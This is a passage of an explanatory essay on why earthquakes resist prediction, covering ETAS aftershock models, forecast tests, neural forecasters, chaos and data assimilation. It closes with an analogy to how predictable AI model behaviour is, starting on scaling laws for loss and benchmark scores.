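The background rate, μ, is the rate of earthquakes not triggered by earlier ones. The sum has one term for each past earthquake, with time t_i and magnitude M_i. M₀ is the smallest magnitude the model includes. The power of ten means that larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks. The denominator is the Omori decay.

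Suppose a region normally has one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every 50 days, so μ is 0.02 per day. Reasonable values for the other parameters are K = 0.008, α = 0.8, c = 0.01 days and p = 1.1. Suppose also that a magnitude 7 earthquake happened ten days ago and a magnitude 6 aftershock happened yesterday.

| Source | Calculation | Earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more per day |
|---|---|---|
| Background | μ | 0.020 |
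| Magnitude 7, ten days ago | 0.008 × 10^2.4 / 10.01^1.1 | 0.159 |
| Magnitude 6, one day ago | 0.008 × 10^1.6 / 1.01^1.1 | 0.315 |
| Total | | 0.494 |

The earthquake rate is about 25 times normal, and the recent magnitude 6 earthquake now contributes twice as much to it as the older magnitude 7. Because both contributions keep falling, the model forecasts 0.38 earthquakes over the next 24 hours, rather than the 0.49 that a constant rate would give. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32 percent.

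The same numbers show how a sequence sustains itself. Over all time, a magnitude 4 earthquake directly triggers an average of 0.127 others, and a magnitude 7 triggers 10^2.4 times as many, or 32. Averaged over all magnitudes with b equal to 1, each earthquake triggers

0.127 × 1 / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 0.63

others. This number, the branching ratio, has to be below 1 or the sequence would never die out. The 32 direct aftershocks have aftershocks of their own, which brings the expected total to about 32 / (1 − 0.63), or 86. By the Gutenberg-Richter law, the largest of 86 earthquakes above magnitude 4 should be about magnitude 5.9. On real faults, the largest aftershock is typically 1.2 units smaller than the main earthquake, which would make it magnitude 5.8.

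ETAS treats foreshocks like any other earthquakes. It draws the magnitude of every triggered earthquake at random from the Gutenberg-Richter law, so a small earthquake occasionally triggers a larger one. Zhuang and Sornette argue that this accounts for most foreshock patterns.

### Why the chance of a large earthquake stays low

In the same region, an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more normally has a 0.002 percent probability on any given day, which corresponds to one every 137 years.

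Now suppose a magnitude 7 earthquake happened two hours ago. The model expects 5.6 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in the next 24 hours, not counting those that new aftershocks trigger. This is about 280 times the normal number. One in 1,000 of them should reach magnitude 7, so the chance of another magnitude 7 earthquake in that time is

5.6 / 1,000 ≈ 0.56 percent

Ogata uses the term probability gain for the probability of an earthquake given a warning sign, divided by the probability without it. Here the gain is 280, but the starting probability is so small that the raised probability is still below 1 percent. The gain would have to be 25,000 for a magnitude 7 earthquake to have a 50 percent chance of happening on a given day. The international commission that reviewed forecasting after the L'Aquila earthquake also concluded that the probability of a large earthquake can rise by orders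 of magnitude but typically stays below 1 percent a day.

Such a forecast can still justify modest precautions, such as keeping people out of damaged buildings or putting rescue teams on standby, but it rarely justifies evacuating a city.

### Measuring how much a forecast knows

To measure predictability, Zhuang and Sornette compare a forecast with a Poisson process, in which earthquakes happen at random at a constant average rate. If λ̄ is that average rate and λ is the changing rate from the model, the information gain per day is

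G = average of λ × log(λ / λ̄)

if the model is correct. Dividing by λ̄ gives the gain per earthquake. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each bit means that the model's rate at the times when earthquakes happen is typically twice the Poisson rate.

Suppose a region has ten earthquakes in 100 days. A model expects eight of them in ten active days and two in the other 90 days, and it turns out to be right. On active days its rate is 0.8 a day, eight times the average. On quiet days its rate is two-ninths of the average. The gain per earthquake is

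0.8 × log₂ 8 + 0.2 × log₂ (2/9) ≈ 2.0 bits

so the model's rate is typically about four times the Poisson rate when an earthquake happens. A forecast that is always equal to the average gains nothing.

Nobody knows the true earthquake rate on a real fault, so researchers calculate the gain from how well each model's probabilities fit the earthquakes that happened. This scoring penalizes models for confident forecasts that turn out wrong.

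Zhuang and Sornette attribute most of the established skill in forecasting when earthquakes occur to clustering, especially aftershocks. Skill in forecasting where they occur comes from clustering and from the concentration of earthquakes along active faults and plate boundaries. Zhuang and Sornette find little established skill in forecasting magnitude beyond the Gutenberg-Richter law. No precursor other than earlier earthquakes has consistently improved forecasts in tests.

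### Eleven years of forecasts made in advance

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international group of scientists, tests models on earthquakes that have not happened yet. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes its California experiment. Research groups submitted their programs, and a testing centre ran them every day without the groups' involvement. At midnight, each program forecast the number of earthquakes expected over the next 24 hours in each map square of 0.1 degrees (about 10 kilometres across) and each magnitude interval of 0.1. The programs could use only earthquakes from before midnight, and nobody updated their parameters during the experiment. This rules out most ways of fitting a method to known results.

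Bayona and colleagues report on 27 models and 51,625 forecasts between August 2007 and August 2018. Of the 21 models for magnitude 3.95 and above, 20 were consistent with the total number of earthquakes, and 15 were consistent with their locations. One version of ETAS forecast 678 earthquakes over the whole period, compared with 579 in its test data.

The result for the total number depends on a generous test, one that allows for clustering. If earthquakes were independent, a forecast of 678 would allow a range of about 627 to 729, and 579 would be too few. Only two models passed a test based on that assumption. Clustering makes yearly totals vary much more, so the generous test is more realistic, but its wide ranges also make it easier to pass.

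The models did worst on the days that mattered most, when the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor-Cucapah earthquake of 2010 and three other major sequences struck. All of them forecast too few earthquakes on those days, because the catalogue at midnight contained little sign of what was coming. After the 2010 earthquake, the forecasts stayed too low for two days before some of them rose to match the number of earthquakes. In the two weeks after most of the other events, forecasts from over 80 percent of the models matched the daily counts.

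Aftershocks can also fail to appear. The magnitude 6.0 South Napa earthquake of 2014 had none of magnitude 3.95 or more.

The experiment included few earthquakes large enough to do much damage. In their supplementary material, Bayona and colleagues compare the models on earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 and above in two periods, one with seven such earthquakes and the other with six. The tests therefore support ETAS and similar models for forecasting moderate aftershocks, but provide little direct evidence about large earthquakes.

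### Neural networks against ETAS

ETAS has only about ten adjustable numbers. Its simplest versions spread aftershocks in a circle, but real aftershocks tend to line up along the fault. Neural networks can learn more complicated patterns from the millions of small earthquakes that modern methods detect. For several years, researchers reported that neural networks forecast earthquakes well, but they often did not compare the networks with a good version of ETAS.

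*EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) reports serious faults in the usual test. The test excluded 14 months of Japanese earthquakes as outliers, including the magnitude 9 Tohoku earthquake of 2011 and its aftershocks. It also alternated training and test periods, which caused data leakage.

None of the five neural models run on a new test built from Californian catalogues beat ETAS overall. The networks did best in quiet periods and worst after large earthquakes. A likely reason is that none of them used the magnitudes of past earthquakes. In the ETAS example above, a magnitude 7 earthquake triggers 250 times as many aftershocks as a magnitude 4, and a model without magnitudes will miss this difference. Some of the networks also used only the last 20 earthquakes, while ETAS uses the whole catalogue.

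In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026), Xiong, Zhao and colleagues gave a neural network the output of ETAS as one of its inputs. They tested it on the 2016–2017 earthquakes in central Italy, including those at Amatrice and Norcia, and scored only forecasts of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more. The network generally predicted the timing better than ETAS when it could also use much smaller earthquakes as input. Without them, most of the advantage disappeared.

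The gain was modest. In the three parts of the sequence, the hybrid assigned a higher likelihood than ETAS did to between 55 and 58 percent of earthquakes. The hybrid also had more data in that comparison, because its input included earthquakes down to about magnitude 1.2, while the input to ETAS went down only to 3.0. The hybrid does not account for location, and it predicted magnitude no better than the Gutenberg-Richter law.

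*Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhu, 2026) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to map future aftershocks. Zhu trained the model on aftershock sequences from 1990 to 2023 and tested it on 80 earthquakes from 2024 and 2025. Given the first 1.6 hours of aftershocks, it predicted the locations of later ones better than the model the USGS uses. For the 2024 Noto earthquake in Japan, for example, it predicted a long band of aftershocks along the fault, while the USGS model predicted a broad circle.

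The USGS model is simpler than ETAS, so Zhu also trained a version of the network on southern California and compared it with ETAS models fitted separately to two areas there. The network scored slightly higher on both the timing and location of earthquakes, though Zhu describes it as matching ETAS overall.

Neural models can now equal ETAS and sometimes beat it, but only on earthquakes that had already happened when the researchers built the models. Such comparisons can easily mislead. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) examines a case in which the result could depend on the smallest magnitude that the researchers treated as fully recorded, or on the random numbers used to start the training. A test like CSEP's would settle which models forecast better, but it would take years.

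### Whether past earthquakes reveal the next magnitude

ETAS assumes that an earthquake's magnitude does not depend on earlier earthquakes. *Earthquake magnitudes depend on seismic history* (Berman, Zlydenko and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption with a neural network. The network took the time and place of an earthquake, along with the earlier catalogue, and estimated the probability of each magnitude. In southern California, Japan and New Zealand, it gained about 0.07 bits per earthquake over the Gutenberg-Richter law. Since 2^0.07 is about 1.05, the network typically gave the true magnitude a probability only 5 percent higher than the law did.

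For some large earthquakes the gain was much greater. It was 3.7 bits for the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake, a factor of 13. But the network's input already specified that an earthquake would happen at that moment and place, which no forecaster would know.

Even the small average gain may not be real. After a large earthquake, instruments miss many small ones, so the catalogue overrepresents large ones. A neural network can learn this pattern and appear to predict magnitudes. Berman and colleagues tried to remove the effect by scoring only earthquakes large enough to be detected at the time. Zhuang and Sornette cite a similar study by Zhan and colleagues (2026), which found no significant dependence in California after a cautious correction for missing earthquakes. They consider a strong, useful effect unlikely but do not rule out a weak one.

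### Forecasts for decades ahead

Long-term forecasts estimate how close a particular fault is to its next large earthquake, usually from a handful of past ones. The estimate can depend heavily on the method, as it does for the Nankai Trough, a plate boundary off southern Japan. Until September 2025, the Japanese government's Earthquake Research Committee put the chance of a magnitude 8 to 9 earthquake there within 30 years at about 80 percent. It then replaced that figure with two ranges, one of 20 to 50 percent and the other of 60 to 90 percent or more.

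The lower range uses only the dates of past earthquakes. Great earthquakes happened there in 1361, 1498, 1605, 1707, 1854 and 1946 (with another in 1944). The five intervals have a mean of 117 years and a standard deviation of 24. By 2025, 79 years had passed. If intervals follow a normal distribution, 5.4 percent are shorter than 79 years and 36.8 percent are shorter than 109, so the chance of an earthquake in the next 30 years is

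(0.368 − 0.054) / (1 − 0.054) ≈ 33 percent

The committee used a different distribution and allowed for the small number of intervals, but this simple estimate falls within its range.

The higher range also uses the height of the land at Murotsu, a harbour that rises in each great earthquake and sinks between them. Traditional estimates of the rise are 1.8 metres in 1707, 1.2 metres in 1854 and 1.15 metres in 1946. Dividing the 1854 rise by the 92 years until the next earthquake gives 1.3 centimetres a year. At that rate, the 1946 rise corresponds to a wait of 88 years, which puts the next earthquake at about 2035.

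The higher range comes from the time-predictable model, which failed at Parkfield. The model also relies on old measurements of harbour depth, and the committee's revision allowed for larger errors in them. The committee concluded that it could not yet choose between the methods on scientific grounds, and advised using the higher range to encourage preparation. The lower range needs fewer doubtful assumptions, though using the higher one may be sensible public policy.

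A fault that has recently had a large earthquake can still be dangerous. In July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck Kamchatka, in eastern Russia, on the plate boundary that had broken in a magnitude 9.0 earthquake in 1952. The plates there approach each other by about 8 centimetres a year, so nearly 6 metres of movement had built up in 73 years. A forecast based simply on where large earthquakes have happened before would have kept this stretch among the most dangerous places in the world, while anyone who thought that a magnitude 9 earthquake uses up a fault's stress for centuries would have considered it relatively safe.

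A magnitude 7.4 earthquake had struck nearby nine days earlier. About one earthquake in 20 is followed within days by a larger one. With b equal to 1, the chance that the larger one is at least 1.4 units larger is 10^(−1.4), or 4 percent, so the chance of a magnitude 8.8 earthquake was roughly

0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2 percent

After the main earthquake, Zhu's model predicted too few aftershocks and did not capture the full length of the rupture, partly because its training data contained few earthquakes of this size.

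### Hazard maps and building codes

Engineers can design a building to survive an earthquake without knowing when it will happen. They use hazard maps, which show for each place the strength of shaking that has a certain chance of being exceeded during the building's life. Seismologists calculate this from the rate of each possible rupture and the shaking it would cause.

In the region of the ETAS example, magnitude 7 earthquakes happen 0.0073 times a year, and those between magnitude 6 and 7 happen 0.066 times a year. Suppose that the larger ones have a 5 percent chance of shaking a certain site harder than 40 percent of gravity, and the smaller ones a 0.06 percent chance. The yearly rate of such shaking is

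0.0073 × 0.05 + 0.066 × 0.0006 ≈ 0.0004

which is a 2 percent chance in 50 years. Maps for building design in the United States have long used this level. The current US standard adjusts it in most places so that a new building has about a 1 percent chance of collapsing in an earthquake over 50 years.

Design also tolerates large errors in the forecast. At many sites, the yearly rate of shaking above a level x falls roughly as x^(−2.5). If earthquakes are really twice as common as seismologists think, the shaking that engineers should design for is only

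2^(1/2.5) ≈ 1.3

times as strong. The disagreement over the Nankai Trough therefore matters much less to an engineer than to someone who wants to know whether the earthquake will come in the next 30 years.

Leaving out a possible rupture is a worse mistake. Before 2011, Japan's committee gave a 99 percent chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off Miyagi within 30 years. It had not considered a magnitude 9 rupture like the one that happened that year, and the tsunami overtopped sea walls built for smaller earthquakes.

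Where the hazard is well known and builders follow the rules, building codes save many lives. In February 2010, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck Chile, which had enforced strict codes for decades, and killed about 500 people, many of them in the tsunami. A month earlier, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake had killed more than 100,000 people in Haiti, which had no national building code, even though it released only about 1/500 as much energy. Haiti's earthquake was much closer to a capital city, which explains part of the difference, but many of its victims died in concrete buildings that a basic seismic code would have prohibited.

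## Hidden state, chaos or missing laws

Observability is how fully one can work out a system's state from the available measurements. It is good for seismic waves, because recordings of earlier earthquakes reveal the stiffness of the rock, but poor for a fault that is about to slip, because the fault's stress and strength vary from place to place, kilometres underground. Besides poor observability, there are three other possible explanations for the failure of earthquake prediction: a fault may magnify tiny differences, the laboratory law of friction may be wrong at depth, or large earthquakes may be too rare to learn from.

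| Explanation | What one would expect if it were the only obstacle |
|---|---|
| Nobody can measure the fault's state | Stress gauges along the whole fault would give the date of the next earthquake, and gauges ten times as accurate would make the date ten times as precise |
| The fault magnifies tiny differences | Better gauges would add only a little warning time |
| The friction law is wrong at depth | Calculated dates would be wrong even with perfect gauges |
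| Large earthquakes are too rare | Predictions would work well on faults that slip often |

Rarity can't be the whole explanation. Kīlauea's crater floor collapsed every few days in 2018, yet a neural network rarely predicted a collapse even 30 seconds ahead. Modellers can calculate the shaking from a magnitude 7.8 earthquake on the southern San Andreas Fault, although no seismometer has recorded one there. They apply the law of wave motion to an assumed slip on the fault, so they don't need examples. Rarity matters most when people have to learn from examples because they don't know the governing law or the system's current state.

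### Whether any small earthquake can grow

The best-known case against prediction is *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted*, a short article that Geller, Jackson and two other geophysicists published in *Science* in March 1997. The article starts from the Gutenberg-Richter law. Earthquakes of all sizes except the very largest follow the same curve, so the large ones don't look like a separate kind of event with its own causes.

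Physicists see the same pattern in systems with self-organised criticality. The standard example is a pile of sand that grows one grain at a time. It steepens until it is barely stable, and after that each new grain may move a few others or bring down a whole side. Geller and colleagues think the Earth is in a similar state, so any small earthquake has some chance of becoming a large one. Whether it does depends on "a myriad of fine details" of the rock, both at the fault and far from it. To predict a large earthquake, scientists would need accurate knowledge of all these details and a theory that turns them into a prediction, and they have neither. Yan Kagan, one of those colleagues, concluded in *Are Earthquakes Predictable?* (1997) that earthquakes probably have no preparatory stage.

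Max Wyss, a geophysicist at the University of Alaska, disagreed. In *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?* (1997), an exchange of letters in *Science*, he pointed out that 10 to 30 percent of large earthquakes have foreshocks, which he took as a sign of some preparatory process. He also argued that the Gutenberg-Richter law describes only the sizes of the cracks that could break. A large earthquake still needs a large store of strain, which takes time to build up.

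The simple fault model by González and colleagues, a row of loaded and empty cells, supports Wyss on the second point. The whole row ruptures more often than the Gutenberg-Richter law predicts, but the combined earthquakes of many such faults, with realistic lengths, follow the law. A region can therefore follow it even if its individual faults are not always on the brink of a large earthquake.

In their reply, Geller and colleagues compared earthquakes to car accidents. We can estimate how many accidents will happen, but not when and where each one will. Speeding often comes before an accident, but most speeding doesn't lead to one. Once a crash has begun, its severity depends on how the cars and drivers interact. They also cited the 1992 Landers earthquake in California, which set off small earthquakes more than 1,000 kilometres away, as evidence that much of the crust is close to failure.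 However, many of those small earthquakes were in volcanic and geothermal areas, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary faults.

The reply lists nearly every obstacle: unknown stress, unknown strength, unknown laws of failure and sensitivity to small details. It doesn't show which matters most. Geller and colleagues wrote that whether prediction is impossible or just "fiendishly difficult" makes no practical difference. That is true for someone deciding whether to evacuate a city, but not for someone deciding whether to drill more boreholes.

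In another letter in the exchange, Richard Aceves and Stephen Park of the University of California, Riverside, argued for patience, because prediction methods based on geophysical measurements were only a few decades old and too few earthquakes had happened near the instruments to test the methods.

In the 1999 *Nature* debate, one geophysicist compared earthquake prediction to alchemy (New Statesman, 2001). Others replied that seismologists could not yet call prediction impossible, because they had measured and understood too little about how ruptures start. According to Zhuang and Sornette, the debate moved the field from asking whether earthquakes are predictable to asking how predictable they are.

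### Intrinsic predictability

In *Earthquake Predictability, Brick by Brick*, Jordan (2006) defined intrinsic predictability as the degree to which a fault's earlier behaviour encodes its future earthquakes. This is a property of the fault and does not depend on what we can measure. A scientific prediction is a testable statement about future earthquakes. A useful prediction must also be accurate and early enough for people to act on. In an opinion piece reprinted by the Seismological Society of America (1997), Geller guessed that a useful prediction would need a 50 percent chance of being right to within a day in time, about 50 kilometres in location and half a unit in magnitude.

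Zhuang and Sornette use a biased coin to show the difference between how predictable something is and how well a forecaster predicts it. Suppose a coin lands heads 25 percent of the time. Nobody can call every toss correctly, but someone who knows the bias gains an average of 0.19 bits per toss over someone who assumes the coin is fair. That gain is the coin's intrinsic predictability. A forecaster who thinks the chance of heads is 40 percent gains only 0.12 bits. One who thinks it is 60 percent does worse than someone who assumes a fair coin, even though the coin is just as predictable.

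Forecasters can learn from their tests that earthquakes are at least as predictable as the best forecast, but not how much more predictable they might be. Zhuang and Sornette suggest one way to detect predictability that a model misses. If the model forecasts real earthquakes better than the artificial ones it generates, real earthquakes must be more orderly than the model implies. The researchers think this may be true of ETAS, because real earthquakes are tied to particular faults and to long-lasting patterns of stress.

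Jordan thought it premature to call prediction impossible. He cited evidence that large earthquakes on some undersea faults might be predictable to within an hour and 30 kilometres. But he wrote that no existing model adequately described even the basic features of a rupture, because nobody yet understood the physics of rock under such extreme conditions. On this view, missing laws are an obstacle to prediction separate from hidden state and chaos.

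### How quickly errors grow

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially until they change the outcome. While an error is still small, it grows roughly as

error after time t = starting error × e^(t/T)

where T is the Lyapunov time, in which the error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Rearranging this gives the horizon, which is how long a forecast remains useful:

horizon = T × ln(largest acceptable error / starting error)

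*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) gives the usual rule of thumb that forecasts become meaningless after two or three Lyapunov times. By then, an error has grown 7- to 20-fold.

Because of the logarithm, making the starting error ten times smaller always adds 2.3 Lyapunov times to the horizon. If T is one day, that is 2.3 days.

In the steady-loading model of a fault, by contrast, the error in the predicted date is proportional to the error in the measured stress, so measuring the stress ten times more precisely makes the date ten times more precise. Such a fault is very sensitive to stress, but it isn't chaotic, and good enough gauges would let us predict its earthquakes.

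### Chaos in laboratory earthquakes

Researchers can investigate which kind of fault is more realistic by studying one whose stress is easy to measure. Gualandi and colleagues analysed 14 laboratory experiments in which a machine squeezed two layers of quartz powder and sheared them at 10 micrometres a second. Sensors recorded the stress 100 times a second. The squeezing force varied between experiments and determined whether the layers slipped slowly, slipped suddenly or alternated between the two.

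The researchers first estimated how many variables are needed to describe the fault. They used only the shear stress, since the other variables affect it and a long, detailed record of it therefore contains information about them. In most experiments, the average was below five variables, but at certain moments the number needed rose to between 12 and 47.

They then built a model using rate-and-state friction, with four variables: sliding speed, shear stress, the porosity of the powder and the pressure in its pores. With the chosen settings, the model slipped in a perfectly regular pattern, but the intervals between slips in the real layers varied by at least a few percent.

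Tiny fluctuations in the stress could explain the difference. In an experiment with a squeezing stress of 13.6 MPa, the stress fluctuated by about 0.006 MPa, or 0.04 percent. When the researchers added random fluctuations of this size to the model's stresses, the model became irregular too. Adding errors only to the model's measurements did not have this effect, so the fluctuations affected the timing of the model's slips. With the fluctuations, the model's Lyapunov time was less than one second.

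The final version of *Deterministic and stochastic chaos characterize laboratory earthquakes* (Gualandi, Faranda and colleagues, 2023) estimates that stress fluctuations of about 0.15 MPa would make the intervals between earthquakes on a natural fault vary by a few percent.

This is good evidence that poor observability isn't the only obstacle. The researchers measured stress far better than anyone can on a natural fault, but still concluded that they could reproduce only the average interval between slips and its spread, not the exact sequence.

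But the experiments do not rule out the other explanations. The sensors did not directly measure sliding speed, porosity or the state variable θ. Gualandi and colleagues call the random term in their model an admission that they don't know how to monitor or describe the remaining variables. Some of what looks like noise may therefore be hidden state. They also had to adjust the standard equations to match experiments on just a few centimetres of powder, making the term for energy lost as waves 35 times its usual size.

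The effect on timing was also small. If the intervals between earthquakes at Parkfield varied by 3 percent, a typical earthquake would come within about nine months of its average date, but they vary by 38 percent. Something else must cause most of the irregularity, and one possibility is that a natural fault has many patches instead of one. *Spatiotemporal forecast of extreme events in a dynamical model of earthquake sequences* simulates a larger fault and finds that its complicated behaviour comes from ruptures that break only part of it. Each rupture leaves an uneven pattern of stress for the next.

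The success of machine learning on laboratory faults is compatible with a Lyapunov time of less than a second. Those programs predict slips in a different apparatus, and they start each estimate from a new stretch of sound, so old errors don't accumulate.

### Slow earthquakes

Slow slip in the Cascadia subduction zone repeats often enough for a similar analysis of a natural fault. *The predictable chaos of slow earthquakes* (Gualandi, Avouac and colleagues, 2020) studied slip there from 2007 to 2017. It again found that fewer than five variables were enough to describe the slip, and that the slip was chaotic rather than random. It estimated that the slip could be predicted only days to weeks ahead.

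Each slow slip lasts for weeks, so the horizon is about as long as the event or shorter. If the same holds for ordinary earthquakes, any warning would be short. *Towards Slow Earthquakes Forecasting* (2020), a conference abstract by the same researchers, gives the typical duration of an earthquake above magnitude 6 as 10 to 100 seconds and suggests that the horizon would be only a fraction of that. For example, if a three-week slow slip is predictable one week ahead, the same ratio would make a 60-second rupture predictable 20 seconds ahead. In Caltech's *Slow Earthquakes in Cascadia are Predictable*, Jean-Philippe Avouac, one of the researchers, suggests a horizon of a few seconds but adds that nobody knows yet.

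Nobody has tested this scaling on ordinary earthquakes, because they are too rare on any one fault. They also differ from slow slip in that the inertia of the moving rock affects how they spread.

A newer study, *Is Seismic Forecasting Possible with Physics-based AI?* (Keane, Poulet and Veveakis, 2026), estimates a longer horizon of about 38 days, using satellite positioning data from New Zealand's Hikurangi subduction zone. In the paper's model, friction heats the fault until minerals release water, which raises the fluid pressure and lets the fault slip. When the method was applied to data from before a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in 2024, its predicted dates were wrong by an average of six days.

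This is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the earthquake. The researchers already knew when it had happened, tested only one earthquake and concentrated on the three stations that best fitted their model. The 38-day horizon is about twice what they found without their physics-based filter, so it partly depends on how they processed the data. Keane and colleagues chose slow slip because it moves the ground steadily for days to weeks. They accept that nobody can measure the initial stress and friction at depth that govern fast earthquakes.

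### Why weather forecasts work

The atmosphere is chaotic too, but meteorologists can usefully forecast the weather about a week ahead, so chaos alone doesn't make prediction hopeless. Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.5°C, and the error doubles every two days. It will reach 8°C after four doublings, or eight days. If the forecast becomes useless at that point, halving the starting error would keep it useful for two more days.

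This works because the starting error is small. Satellites, weather balloons, aircraft and ground stations constantly measure the atmosphere. Meteorologists also know the equations for how air moves, although they have to approximate details such as individual clouds.

The starting error for faults is very large. The range of estimates for the stress near Ridgecrest is five times as wide as the rise in stress between earthquakes in the Parkfield example. A forecaster with that much uncertainty couldn't tell whether a fault had just slipped or was about to. Because the starting error already exceeds the largest acceptable error, the forecast has no useful horizon, however slowly errors grow.

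Seismologists have other clues, such as the date of the last earthquake and how fast strain is building up. At Parkfield, these clues were not enough to predict the next earthquake even to within ten years. Measurement is therefore the first limit on prediction, and chaos would become the main one only if measurements were much better.

Paul Silver of the Carnegie Institution of Washington similarly compared predicting earthquakes without better observations to trying to predict "the weather without satellites" (Ochert, 1999, *Quake hopes razed as accurate forecasting falls flat*). He also pointed out that volcanic eruptions are chaotic, yet scientists have predicted some of them in time to evacuate people.

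Chaos may also make the details of a forecast unreliable long before it affects the broad outline. *How to test for partially predictable chaos* gives the example of a forecaster who can be confident that an area of low pressure will form, but not of its exact extent or depth. Similarly, it could be possible to predict the decade of a fault's next earthquake but not the day.

### Correcting a forecast with new data

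Meteorologists keep the starting error small with data assimilation, which combines a model's forecast with new measurements to estimate the present state. Werner, Ide and Sornette, in *Earthquake Forecasting Based on Data Assimilation*, describe it as a cycle. The model forecasts the next state, new measurements correct the forecast, and the corrected state is the starting point for the next one. In the simplest case, with one quantity, the correction is

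new estimate = forecast + K × (measurement − forecast)

K = F² / (F² + M²)

where F is the typical error of the forecast and M is that of the measurement. Suppose the model forecasts 14°C with an error of 2°C, and a thermometer reads 11°C with an error of 1°C. K is then 0.8 and the new estimate is 11.6°C, with an error of about 0.9°C. The result is more accurate than either the forecast or the thermometer alone. Weather services do this several times a day for millions of values, which repeatedly shrinks the errors that chaos has enlarged.

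Nobody measures the stress on most of a stuck fault, so M is effectively infinite, K is zero, and the estimate never improves. González and colleagues point out that the World Stress Map, the best worldwide collection of stress measurements, consists of averages over time at scattered points. It can't show how stress on a fault changes from month to month.

Werner and colleagues describe two further difficulties. Standard methods of data assimilation are designed for quantities that change continuously, like temperature, but an earthquake catalogue is a list of separate events. Many also assume that errors follow a bell curve, which describes earthquakes poorly.

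Modellers can still use past ruptures as data. In 2000, Steven Ward made a model of the San Francisco Bay Area's faults reproduce the slip of the 1906 earthquake, then ran it for 3,000 simulated years. As González and colleagues note, one earthquake probably leaves too many possible starting states, and a chaotic model will turn them into very different futures. More earthquakes would narrow the range, but the record of a single fault rarely includes even ten large ones, which makes it harder to infer the fault's state. In the laboratory, a long record of one variable contained information about the others, but on a natural fault such a record would take thousands of years to collect.

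Tests on simulated faults show what better data might achieve. *Estimating the occurrence of slow slip events and earthquakes* uses an ensemble Kalman filter to estimate the stress, slip rate and θ at one point of a simulated fault from noisy stress data. The filter runs many slightly different copies of a model and estimates F from their spread. *Spatiotemporal forecast of extreme events in a dynamical model of earthquake sequences* forecasts the largest slow slips on a chaotic simulated fault. *Data Assimilation in Machine-Learned Reduced-order Model of Chaotic Earthquake Sequences* (Kaveh, Avouac and Stuart, 2025) presents a simplified model that is easier to combine with the sparse, blurry data available for real faults.

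In these tests, chaos does not prevent useful forecasts. But the researchers chose the friction law themselves, which nobody can do for a real fault. Avouac (2025) warns in *Earthquake Predictability, Insight From Dynamical Models of Earthquake Sequences* that it is "far from warranted" to assume such forecasts would work in nature.

### Three conditions for prediction

To predict an individual earthquake, we would need to infer the fault's state from measurements and know its constitutive relation. Errors would also have to grow slowly enough for those measurements to remain useful.

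| System | Can one measure the state? | Do small errors stay small? | Is the constitutive relation known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic waves from a known slip | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in soft soil under strong shaking |
| Weather | Mostly, and continually | No, but slowly enough for forecasts of about a week | Mostly |
| Laboratory fault | Stress yes, other variables only indirectly | Not for long | Roughly |
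| Natural fault before an earthquake | Hardly at all | Probably not | Only from small samples |

Seismic waves meet all three conditions, but only if the slip is known.

Strength in one condition can sometimes make up for weakness in another. Frequent measurements of the atmosphere compensate for its chaos. For seismic waves, a reliable law compensates for patchy data, because seismologists can use it to work out the stiffness of rock that no drill has reached. On a natural fault, they lack both the state and the law, and each gap makes the other harder to fill. They would need measurements of stress to test a friction law at depth, and a trustworthy friction law to work out the stress from movements at the surface.

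## Which AI behaviour is predicted well and which poorly

Developers of AI models can predict some results of training quite accurately, including average scores on many tests. They are much worse at predicting what a model will do in a kind of situation that nobody has tried. This resembles the split between seismic waves and fault slip, and one can set out the parallel as an argument:

1. Some properties of AI models follow smooth trends that developers can measure.
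2. What a model does in a new situation depends on its dispositions, meaning what it would tend to do in each kind of situation.
3. Tests record what a model does in the situations tested. They do not directly reveal its dispositions.
4. Success in predicting the smooth trends is therefore no evidence that anyone can predict behaviour in new situations.

In the same way, accurate travel times for seismic waves are no reason to trust a date for the next earthquake.

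*The Fault Beneath Silicon Valley*, by the blogger elmerdata, also compares AI with earthquakes, but the comparison is about whether people get a chance to learn from a disaster, not about hidden stress or hidden dispositions.

### Training loss

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it on a huge amount of text and measure how well it predicts:

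loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trace the study of how loss falls with scale to Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. Such relationships are called scaling laws. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues used the form

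loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

With E = 1.7, A = 400, B = 410, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which are close to the values Hoffmann's team fitted, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text should have a loss of 1.95. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens takes about four times as much computing and lowers the loss to 1.90. The probability the model typically gives to the correct token rises from 14.3 to 15.0 percent.

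Developers can fit a curve to the losses of small models and use it to predict the loss of a large one before paying to train it. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI similarly predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Performance on individual problems could get worse with scale, even though the average improved smoothly.

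### Benchmark scores

Developers care more about what a model can do than about its loss, so they also try to predict scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Krajewski and colleagues predict them directly from C, the number of arithmetic operations in training:

−ln(score) = A / C^α

The score is a fraction between 0 and 1, and A and α differ between benchmarks. If α is 0.2 and a model scores 50 percent, ten times as much computing lowers −ln(score) from 0.69 to 0.44, which raises the score to 65 percent.

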